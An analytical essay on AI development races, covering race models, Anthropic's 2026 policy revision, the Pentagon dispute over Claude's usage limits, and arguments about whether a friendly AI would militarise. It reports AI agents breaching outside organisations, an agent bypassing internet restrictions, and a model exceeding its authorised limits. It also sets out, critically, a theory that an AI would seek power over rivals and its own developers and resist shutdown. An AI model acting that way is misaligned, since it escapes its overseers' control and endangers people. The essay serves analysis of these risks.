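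Under the 2013 payoffs, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, racing is worth 0.4 to the leader and 0.2 to the runner-up. If the runner-up drops out, the leader can build its AI with complete safety, and the payoffs rise to 1 for the leader and 0.5 for the runner-up. At enmity of 1, the runner-up would get nothing by dropping out, but a coin toss for the right to build would still be worth 0.5 to each team.

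The bargain is hard to keep. Once the leader has slowed down to be completely safe, the runner-up at enmity 0.5 could re-enter with a safety level just under 0.8 and win. Winning that way is worth almost 0.8 to it, compared with 0.5 for keeping the bargain. Ord's options are better for everyone in the 2013 model too, but the teams in that model can't commit to them. So the disagreement is mostly about whether companies can make enforceable agreements, which the mathematics doesn't settle.

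Even without an agreement, developers aren't always tempted to reduce safety. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, an online essay, gives a condition for two equally safe rivals. A small reduction in safety benefits a developer only if the percentage fall in its chance of building a safe AI, divided by the percentage rise in its chance of winning, is less than the enmity. For example, if the reduction makes the AI 1% less likely to be safe and the developer 3% more likely to win, the developer benefits only when enmity is above about a third.

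A 2023 essay in Time objected to describing AI development as an arms race, because the AI itself may be the winner, so rushing can be the losing move. This is a good argument against racing a rival whose victory would be tolerable, but it is weaker when the rivals are bitter enemies. In the 2013 model, teams know that a reckless winner will probably cause a disaster, and they still rush when losing to a rival seems almost as bad.

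### How much does safety cost?

Every model here that ends in recklessness assumes that developers must give up some speed or capability to make a system safe. In the 2013 model, each unit of safety lowers a developer's score by one unit. If it lowers the score by k units instead, the same reasoning gives the leader a safety level of Δ/(ke). With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, halving k from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 60% to 20%, and at k = 0.4 the risk disappears, even though the developers are no friendlier or slower. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest steering research towards kinds of AI where developers gain little from being reckless.

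How much a safeguard sets a developer back depends on the safeguard. Inoculation prompting, the training method described earlier, led one small model to cheat less and solve more problems than ordinary training did, so in that case the safeguard improved performance. Anthropic (2026), in *Anthropic’s Responsible Scaling Policy*, reported that it introduced its "ASL-3" safeguards, which include filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, at "reasonable costs". This is the company's own judgement, and it gave no figures.

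Other safeguards inevitably slow a developer down. Shulman and Armstrong pointed out in a 2011 outline of an earlier race model that more computing power lets AI systems work much faster, or in much greater numbers, but makes detailed human supervision impossible. A developer who insists on supervision has to give up some of that speed. They also expected the lead to go to whoever was most optimistic or careless about the risks, so a race might produce unsafe AI even if most developers judged the danger correctly.

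### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic wrote that it couldn't commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

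The reason it gave resembles the logic of a race model. It said that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.

The 2013 example shows how this could happen and what it assumes. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the runner-up's is 0.2. If the leader switches to complete safety and the runner-up doesn't react, the runner-up wins and the risk of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. But the runner-up could then raise its safety to almost 0.8 and still win, which would cut the risk to a little over 20%. Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest if its rivals would stay careless after the pressure on them eased. Anthropic said the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it was acting on a forecast.

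Anthropic did promise to delay in some circumstances. If it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and it is clear that nobody else will have one soon, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This is close to the behavior of the leader in the 2013 paper, which is as careful as its lead allows and no more. Anthropic also promised that if all competitors with such models can show strong safety measures, it will match them, delaying if necessary.

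Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, the most dangerous situation in the 2013 model. In April, Anthropic added that it might pause in other cases too, and called that month's changes mostly clarifications. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" in those cases, but it could keep that promise and still decide not to pause.

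The revision has explanations besides competition. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the thresholds in the old policy had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies weren't finished until more powerful models were out. The company also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation.

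It also doubted that one company could meet the strictest requirements, citing the research organisation RAND's judgement that securing a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". A developer without competitors couldn't do this either, but it could wait until it was possible, so even this explanation depends partly on the race.

The policy's history also contains evidence against a race to the bottom, since rivals can copy safeguards as well as drop them. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and some companies introduced similar filters against biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* judged it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep promises it wouldn't follow, but raised the concern that others would use the revision as an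 excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### The pauses of 2026

Within months of the revision, both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work for safety reasons. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

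Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The revised policy didn't require this.

OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. It announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

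In the 2013 model, bitter rivals in a close race would not have made the summer pauses or shelved a release. But the pauses probably did little competitive harm. OpenAI began rolling out its previous model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after it ended the hold on its largest run. Stopping for two weeks and still releasing a leading model doesn't show that a company would stop for a year. The shelved release is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI gave up a product while its competitors were still releasing theirs.

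The companies also had self-interested reasons to pause. A US senator had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in by mid-September, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). An agent that attacks outsiders exposes its developer to lawsuits, and customers may not want one that ignores its limits. Fixing this kind of fault also makes the product better, so it may involve little trade-off between safety and performance.

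Protecting a model from the most capable state hackers, by contrast, is expensive, customers would hardly notice it, and most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. That difference may be why Anthropic stopped promising such measures unconditionally in February but paused risky training in August. Competitive pressure should be stronger on safeguards that mainly protect others than on those that also protect the developer. Two companies' decisions over eight months fit that pattern but can't establish it, particularly since nobody knows what either would have done without rivals. The companies' leaders do seem to feel the pressure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for the industry to coordinate its pace.

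## What have armed forces asked AI companies to change?

The US defence department wants AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. The demand appears in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the department has called itself since September 2025. Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, sent the strategy to senior leaders as a memo on 9 January. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, that "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

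The memo doesn't define alignment. The sentence that mentions it is in a paragraph about learning speed and deployment times, so Hegseth may have meant agreement among offices, not whether a model pursues what people want it to. The practical effect is similar either way, because other parts of the memo loosen the checks on the AI itself. It orders the removal of "blockers" in testing, certification and security approval, and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The department also wants the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying them.

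Under the memo, the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and officials had 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The memo also rules out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. This demand concerns training rather than contracts, and it's unclear whether it covers refusals, since a refusal isn't a false answer.

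Hegseth's memo applies the same trade-off between speed and alignment to chatbots for three million staff and to AI agents for "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The trade-off is easier to accept for the chatbots, because a model that sometimes misreads an instruction is a nuisance when it drafts a travel form but can be deadly when it helps carry out a strike.

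### How the dispute with Anthropic unfolded

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of the dispute that followed. In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the US defence department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for its own staff, and the department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which were on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a human decision.

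Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued about these limits by email with Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, from December to March. A court released the emails in June. Constantin (2026) concluded in *Anthropic*, a report for the news site The Next Web, that the two men were fighting over who decides how the military uses AI, not over access to Claude. Amodei wrote that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

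Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the department would need to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its usage limits. He took this to mean that Anthropic wanted an approval role in military operations. Anthropic presented its position very differently, and the court found no evidence that the company had asked for anything beyond the usage limits.

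The department then became more suspicious after an Anthropic executive, talking to a software contractor, questioned Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), media reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Nobody disputes that Amodei told the department Anthropic had no objection to that use.

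On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

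On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred all military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence. He formally designated the company on 3 March under two laws. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

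The department still used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This weakens the claim that Claude was an urgent danger, although the department could have depended on Claude while distrusting Anthropic.

### What other companies accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and a principle of human responsibility for the use of force. He also said the department already reflected both principles in law and policy,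 and that OpenAI would add technical safeguards.

In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". OpenAI had just taken his customer, so his word shouldn't settle the matter. Still, the two approaches protect against different things. A contract that repeats existing law and policy gives little protection if the government changes that policy, whereas Anthropic wanted limits that would remain even then. A technical layer can stop a use that a contract merely forbids, but only if the company runs the layer.

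### Which safeguards were at issue?

The California court described three layers of protection in Claude. They differ between the commercial version and Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers.

| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov | What removing it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Makes Claude follow human values and intentions more reliably, and refuse some requests | Tailored to government work | Change the behaviour of the model itself |
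| Filters | Detect harmful activity and sometimes block it | Record risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and block nothing | Very little, since they don't block anything |
| Usage policy | Forbids a wide range of uses | Has fewer restrictions, but always had the two limits | Leave the model unchanged and take away Anthropic's contractual right to object |

The negotiations were about the usage policy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called it "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic couldn't enforce it by technical means or see how the department used Claude. If Anthropic had signed on 27 February, Claude Gov's answers would not have changed the next day.

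The terms still offer some protection. A military lawyer who reads the contract may stop a project that breaches it, and an official who wants to ignore it has to take a legal risk. But this protection depends on the good faith of the department, which wanted the terms removed. The department was already able to break the terms secretly, but it wanted the right to act without breaking them.

By September, the legal argument had shifted to trained refusals. The appeals court treated Anthropic's practice of training Claude to refuse certain tasks as a form of manipulation that the department could guard against. As part of its evidence, the court cited a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where Claude had refused some researchers' prompts. The CDC was using the commercial model at the time, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

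Removing trained refusals would affect safety much more than removing a contract term, because it changes how the model responds to everyone who uses that version. Experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that the retraining could also worsen the model's behaviour in other areas, though nobody has reported testing this on Claude Gov.

In 2002, Yudkowsky predicted that a general would want the AI to be a tool and would object when it developed a conscience. In this case, the company objected to the department's request before the AI needed to, and the department punished the company.

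The department has also described the limits inconsistently in public. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbade weapons development and "battlefield management applications", as Freedom Bunker reported. But according to RedState, which was sympathetic to the government, Anthropic had allowed Claude to be used in weapons development. The court's order also records that the company gave up most of its restrictions during the talks. Michael may have been describing Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms, which are stricter.

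### The best case for each side

The department's best argument is that such decisions belong to an elected government, not a company. The limits are also unclear in some cases. A ship's defences may need to shoot down incoming missiles faster than any sailor can approve each shot. A commander might not know whether using Claude for this counts as autonomous warfare, and he may lose the ship if he has to ask a company during an attack.

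The department also worried about unplanned refusals, since a language model can decline a request for reasons its developer didn't foresee. At the appeal hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If a supplier has deliberately trained its model to refuse some requests, the customer has more reason to wonder what else the model might refuse.

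Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons was mainly about whether its models were reliable enough. Amodei wrote that the limits came from the company's understanding of how its models fail, and that it was "not second-guessing" the department's expertise in running operations. Anthropic knows more than the department about Claude's training but less about war, and both kinds of knowledge matter in judging whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a civilian. A supplier that thinks its product will kill the wrong people has good reason to refuse to sell it for use in autonomous weapons.

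Surveillance is different because Claude might be very good at it. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". An agency that once needed thousands of analysts to combine people's records could do it with software, without breaking any law that Congress wrote with human analysts in mind. "All lawful uses" would therefore allow more as the models improve, even if the law doesn't change. This seems to be the strongest objection to the department's wording, and the department's point about elected governments doesn't fully resolve it, because elected lawmakers never considered these uses.

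The department had good reasons to find another supplier, and Anthropic offered to help it do that. Those reasons don't justify barring contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic, and the department's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such a ban.

### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures early in the case. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

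She also found that Anthropic didn't fit the law the department had used, Section 3252. That law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national-security system or maliciously add unwanted functions to it. Lin thought that openly insisting on contract terms was nothing like sabotage. The government first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation, but later dropped this claim because Anthropic can't access, change or switch off a model once it is on the department's systems. The government still feared that the company might poison a future version. Lin pointed out that the department tests each new version and decides whether to deploy it.

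The other designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

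FASCSA refers to "any person" who might manipulate a product, rather than to an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task. He saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but intentions don't matter under this law. He wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might redesign Claude so that it wouldn't do work the department considered authorised and necessary (Associated Press, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). He also warned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

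The two rulings can both stand because only one of the laws requires a bad motive. Steptoe explains that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought both did. But the difference between the laws doesn't fully explain why the rulings differ. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while the appeals court rejected the same complaint about a designation that Hegseth made on the same day. The courts also read the same incidents differently. In Lin's view, Anthropic had helped to fix a CDC problem, and a question about an operation had led to nothing. The majority in Washington thought both incidents gave the department reason to worry.

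The majority defines manipulation so broadly that it covers nearly every developer of a commercial language model, since they all train their models to behave in some ways and not others. The government had conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model. The majority's reading of the law therefore gives the secretary wide discretion over which developers to exclude.

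For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in department work. Contractors can still use Claude for other business, and Lin blocked the government-wide ban. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says Anthropic's court loss in Washington was enough to expose contractors to legal trouble. It also notes that the court's majority relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to send the department altered updates.

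### What has happened since September

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. By 20 November, the court hadn't announced a decision.

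Seventeen former national security officials have supported Anthropic's request. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" leads to a designation.

Their concern fits the earlier example of two developers who supply rival armies, where a buyer's penalty cut the reward for dropping a safeguard alone from 4 to 2. Suppose the buyer also penalises any developer that keeps its safeguard by slightly more than 1. If both keep their safeguards, each then gets slightly less than 2, which is less than it would get by dropping its safeguard alone. Each developer now does better by dropping its safeguard, whatever the other does. A large customer can therefore encourage developers to keep a safeguard or to drop it, depending on which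 choice it penalises.

Anthropic has survived the penalty. The company told the California court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, but it went public on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A company with that much civilian business can afford to lose a military customer. A small firm that depends on defence contracts probably can't, and the public will pay much less attention when it gives up its safeguards.

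### Does the military itself need safer AI?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that armed forces harm themselves when they loosen safety standards. Engineers have long judged defence and other safety-critical systems against risk thresholds, or limits on the acceptable risk of failure, which were first developed in work on nuclear systems during the Cold War. Khlaaf and West say AI companies and some AI safety organisations have replaced these methods with vaguer ones, and have used talk of an arms race to justify faster military adoption. They call the result a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a country that rushes out insecure AI for fear of falling behind weakens its own defences.

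Such thresholds can be very strict. In civil aviation, for example, regulators want a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, so engineers also analyse each component and add backups. Nobody knows how to analyse a large language model that way, because its behaviour comes from billions of weights that engineers didn't set individually.

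Khlaaf and West's argument supports Anthropic only in part, because they object to AI companies deciding what level of risk is acceptable. Anthropic did that when it judged Claude ready for some military work but not for autonomous weapons. Khlaaf and West want developers to meet standards that the public has agreed on through its institutions.

The department already has rules of this kind for weapons. The January 2023 version of its Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It doesn't ban these weapons, so a contract for all lawful uses could include them. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't specify what level is appropriate. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials review a weapon before development starts and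 again before troops receive it.

The directive's more specific testing rules require a weapon to work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. If it can't complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or request an operator's input. Engineers must retest it after changes, including those caused by machine learning, to check that its safety features still work. These rules address the problem with the earlier border simulation, where the guarantee held only for the kinds of incidents the engineers had tested.

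The January memo makes such rules harder to rely on. The directive is department policy, not a statute, and the new board can waive requirements that aren't statutory, so the department can relax its own requirements without asking Congress. Hegseth also ordered officials to bring existing AI policy into line with the memo. None of this shows that the department has fielded an autonomous weapon without proper tests.

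Time is the other difficulty. To show with 95% confidence that a model makes a particular dangerous mistake less than once in 1,000 cases, testers need about 3,000 realistic trials in which it never makes that mistake. If a new model must be in service within 30 days of release, they must run 100 trials a day. Software can run that many in an afternoon, but a field exercise with vehicles, jamming and people playing the enemy can't. The 30-day goal is sensible for a writing assistant but not for a model that helps choose targets, particularly because language models have behaved erratically in some simulated wars.

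Supporters of the memo could reply that slow testing also leads to deaths. Soldiers who wait two years for a better way to spot incoming drones may die in the meantime, and the old system also makes mistakes. This is a good argument for using a new system once tests show that it is better than the old one, but nobody knows whether it is better without the tests.

Both sides in the Anthropic case claimed to want reliability. Katsas worried that a model might stop when it should act, and Amodei worried that it might take actions it shouldn't. Removing refusals fixes the first problem but not the second, and may make the second worse, so an army needs to measure both.

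### Competition over adoption, and what is known about China

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the working group that drafted the original 2012 version of the directive, doubts that "arms race" is the right term. His *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) pointed out that an arms race normally means rapid growth in rivals' military spending, and that AI was a tiny part of defence budgets, with one estimate for the US at about $5 billion in 2020, or 0.7% of its defence budget. He thinks states compete mainly over how well and how fast their armed forces adopt AI, because most of the technology comes from civilian companies and spreads quickly.

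A race to adopt AI quickly endangers safety more than a spending race would. An army can buy more tanks without testing each one less, but an obvious way to adopt AI faster than its rivals is to shorten the testing. Scharre mainly fears that each side will cut corners because it believes the other is doing so. Hegseth's memo closely fits Scharre's description. In it, Hegseth treats adoption rates as "decisive variables" and orders monthly reports on how fast projects deploy AI.

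Whether the fear is justified depends on what rivals are doing, and the evidence on China is uneven. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has made it an official goal to develop "intelligentised" warfare, which is built around AI. In *Harnessed Lightning*, Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy (2021) examined 343 of the PLA's AI contracts from 2020 and estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Their data came from public procurement records, which leave out secret programmes, so the true figure could be much higher.

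Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with links to the PLA had built a military model, ChatBIT, on Llama, a model whose weights the US company Meta had released publicly. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but a purely contractual safeguard is weak once others have the weights. Meta had no practical way to stop the researchers, whereas Anthropic could at least take its customer to court.

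Much less is known about how the PLA makes its AI safe. Contracts and research papers show what it wants to buy or build, but rarely what has reached combat units or how well it works there. China has no public counterpart to the Anthropic case, in which emails and court orders show what the armed forces asked a developer to remove. A Chinese company would find it hard to refuse openly, because the country's intelligence law requires organisations to assist with state intelligence work. But the PLA has its own reasons to want weapons that obey, since the Communist Party insists on firm control of the armed forces and would have little use for a system its commanders can't predict.

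American officials can't tell from public evidence whether shorter testing matches what China does or goes further. In the 2013 race model, bitter rivals could each choose complete safety if nobody knew how capable any team was. Hegseth responds to uncertainty in the opposite way in his memo, where he assumes a race and tells the department to move faster.

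## Would rivals force a friendly AI to fight, or leave it to lose?

Armies and competitors put pressure on an AI system's developers, but rivals can also change what the system itself has reason to do. A friendly AI might arm itself and become a danger to the people it wants to help, or it might hold back and lose control of the future to AI systems that don't. Both outcomes are possible, but the arguments that either is nearly inevitable depend on conditions that may not hold.

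### Why a benevolent AI might arm itself

Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* that even a perfectly benevolent AI will seek the means to defeat its rivals. They call this a militarisation drive. They build on a 2008 paper by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who argued that AI systems with very different goals would share some subgoals, which researchers call convergent subgoals. For example, an AI that wants to cure diseases and one that wants to win at chess will both do better if they keep running and have more computers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's later list of these subgoals also includes protecting one's goals from change, becoming more intelligent and developing better technology.

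The argument then runs as follows.

1. A self-improving AI will try to survive, gather resources and protect its goals, because these help with almost any aim.
2. If its goals have no limit in space or time, or at least cover the whole Earth, they will clash with the goals of governments, other developers and other AIs. Benevolence doesn't prevent this, because an AI that wants to protect everyone has to be able to reach everyone.
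3. The AI therefore has a reason to gain power over its rivals, including rivals that don't exist yet. Its own developers may count as rivals too, since they can switch it off.
4. To win, it needs instruments that can kill opponents or change their will without negotiation. Turchin and Denkenberger define militarisation this way, so the term covers hacking as well as missiles.
5. Other AIs prepare in response, which gives the first AI more reason to continue.
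6. An AI that stays out of the contest loses it. Even an AI that doesn't normally maximise anything must either lose or behave for a while as if winning were its only goal, much as civilians put on uniforms in wartime.

Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that military AI will "almost inevitably arise" when an AI tries to take over the world.

### What fighting could do to a friendly AI

A benevolent AI would prefer not to harm anyone, but Turchin and Denkenberger argue that if its victory is in doubt, it will sacrifice some people for a much better future because the expected benefits are greater. As an invented example, suppose the AI believes that a hostile rival would kill all 8 billion people, and that a strike killing 10 million would raise its own chance of winning by one percentage point. The strike would save 80 million lives on average, so an AI that simply maximises lives saved would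 attack.

The answer reverses if the strike raises the chance of winning by less than an eighth of a percentage point, and nobody can forecast a war that precisely. Turchin and Denkenberger themselves regard this kind of reasoning as a way for an AI to fail. They compare it with communism, whose supporters accepted millions of deaths for an ideal society that never arrived. They also expect a young AI short of time to choose simple, brutal plans, because better ones take longer to work out. It might provoke a nuclear war to stop new rivals from appearing.

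However, an AI could treat killing bystanders as forbidden, whatever its forecast. It would then refuse the strike even when the forecast was right, and might lose as a result.

In the chapter, Turchin and Denkenberger also warn that an AI's values may drift towards its military subgoals. An AI that has become good at violence will find it an easy and tested way to solve problems. They point to arms industries that lobby governments for more military action, and to the Soviet Union, which spent enormous sums on its forces while claiming to put workers first. An AI could also keep finding new enemies to prepare for, such as its own copies or hypothetical aliens.

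This claim fits poorly with the start of the argument, because one of an AI's convergent subgoals is to protect its goals from change. An AI that is good at this should resist the drift. But it could keep its benevolent goal and never act on it, because there would always be another threat to deal with first. For the people waiting for its help, the result would be much the same as if the goal had drifted.

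Turchin and Denkenberger claim that two friendly AIs could fight each other. If they recognised each other as friendly and had the same goals, one could switch itself off. If their goals differed slightly, they could merge or cooperate. But each may suspect the other of lying about its goals, and even source code can be fake, so both will arm unless both can prove their intentions.

Suppose each AI values a peaceful shared future at 100, an armed truce at 60 and a takeover by a hostile impostor at 0. An AI that disarms gets 100 if the other is friendly and disarms too, and 0 if the other is an impostor, so disarming is worthwhile only if it is more than 60% sure that the other is friendly. Two friendly AIs that are each 55% sure will both stay armed, even though both are telling the truth about being friendly and would prefer peace. Yudkowsky expected two copies of one Friendly AI to stop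 fighting once they could talk, but in his scenario the copies trusted each other's reports.

A war between two such AIs could kill many people by accident, because the AIs' hardware would be in places where people live. Turchin and Denkenberger also imagine each AI threatening to torture humans unless the other switches itself off, which could work because both care about human suffering. Such threats are less plausible from friendly AIs, because an AI that would carry one out isn't friendly in Yudkowsky's sense, and the other AI may know that a friendly one is bluffing.

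### When would the drive disappear?

The argument that an AI would be driven to militarise depends on the AI having unbounded goals, rivals of comparable power and no agreement that the rivals can trust. The argument is much weaker if any one of these conditions does not hold.

An AI whose job is to guard one border until a treaty takes effect has little reason to seek power over the whole world. Turchin and Denkenberger reply that an AI without such ambitions will have little effect on world events, and that others may gain an advantage by ignoring such limits. But this is a claim about who will win, not evidence that a friendly AI must want to dominate. An AI with limited goals can also matter a great deal if a powerful state supports it. The AI guarding the border would still have reason to defend itself, but defending one border is a much smaller task than defeating every possible rival.

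Whether rivals are comparable depends partly on timing. Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that if 1,000 teams each finish at a random moment within one year, about eight hours will separate the first success from the second. They call this figure a median, but it is closer to the average gap, which is a year divided by 1,001, or 8.75 hours. The median is about six hours.

They concede that most of the 1,000 or so teams they had in mind were working on narrow AI, not general intelligence. With ten teams, the average gap between finishes is 33 days, or about 11 months if the teams finish at random over ten years. Real teams may finish closer together than chance would suggest, because a team that hears of another's success may rush to start its own AI before it is ready. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed their telephone patents within hours of each other in 1876.

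The same lead can be trivial or decisive, depending on how fast the first AI improves. If it doubles its abilities every day, a lead of 8.75 hours makes it about 1.3 times as capable as the second AI, while a lead of 33 days makes it billions of times as capable. If it doubles them every month, a 33-day lead makes it only about twice as capable. Bostrom expects the leader to pull further ahead because improvement gets easier, whereas the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued that progress may slow as intelligence rises, which would let others catch up.

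An AI with a very large lead could be gentle. Turchin and Denkenberger think that an AI with its own advanced nanotechnology could probably take over the world without killing anyone. It would still try to prevent new rivals from emerging, though, and if it disabled a government's nuclear weapons, that government would see this as an act of war. Gaining such a lead is also dangerous, because a state that expects to lose everything has a reason to strike first.

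Staying armed would waste resources if the AIs had a trustworthy agreement. If the two AIs in the example could each become 90% sure that the other was friendly, perhaps by inspecting its code, both could disarm. But trust isn't enough if an AI would gain more from attacking than from peace. Turchin and Denkenberger cite a 2016 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which rational agents trade and cooperate only while this gains them more than taking resources by force. Peace is therefore easier to keep when defence is strong and attacks use up a lot of resources.

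"Almost inevitably" is therefore too strong. An AI could also arm itself without becoming unfriendly. It could keep a rule never to attack first, though that rule didn't prevent a war in the earlier border example.

### Could a safe AI copy its rivals?

If a friendly AI holds back, its rivals may overtake it. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) examines a hopeful view of this problem. The assumption is that whatever strategy an unaligned AI might use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could use an equivalent one and gain about as much "flexible influence". This is influence they can later use for whatever they turn out to want. In practice, the humans would rely on aligned AI to carry out the strategy.

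The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra move never hurts, so the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

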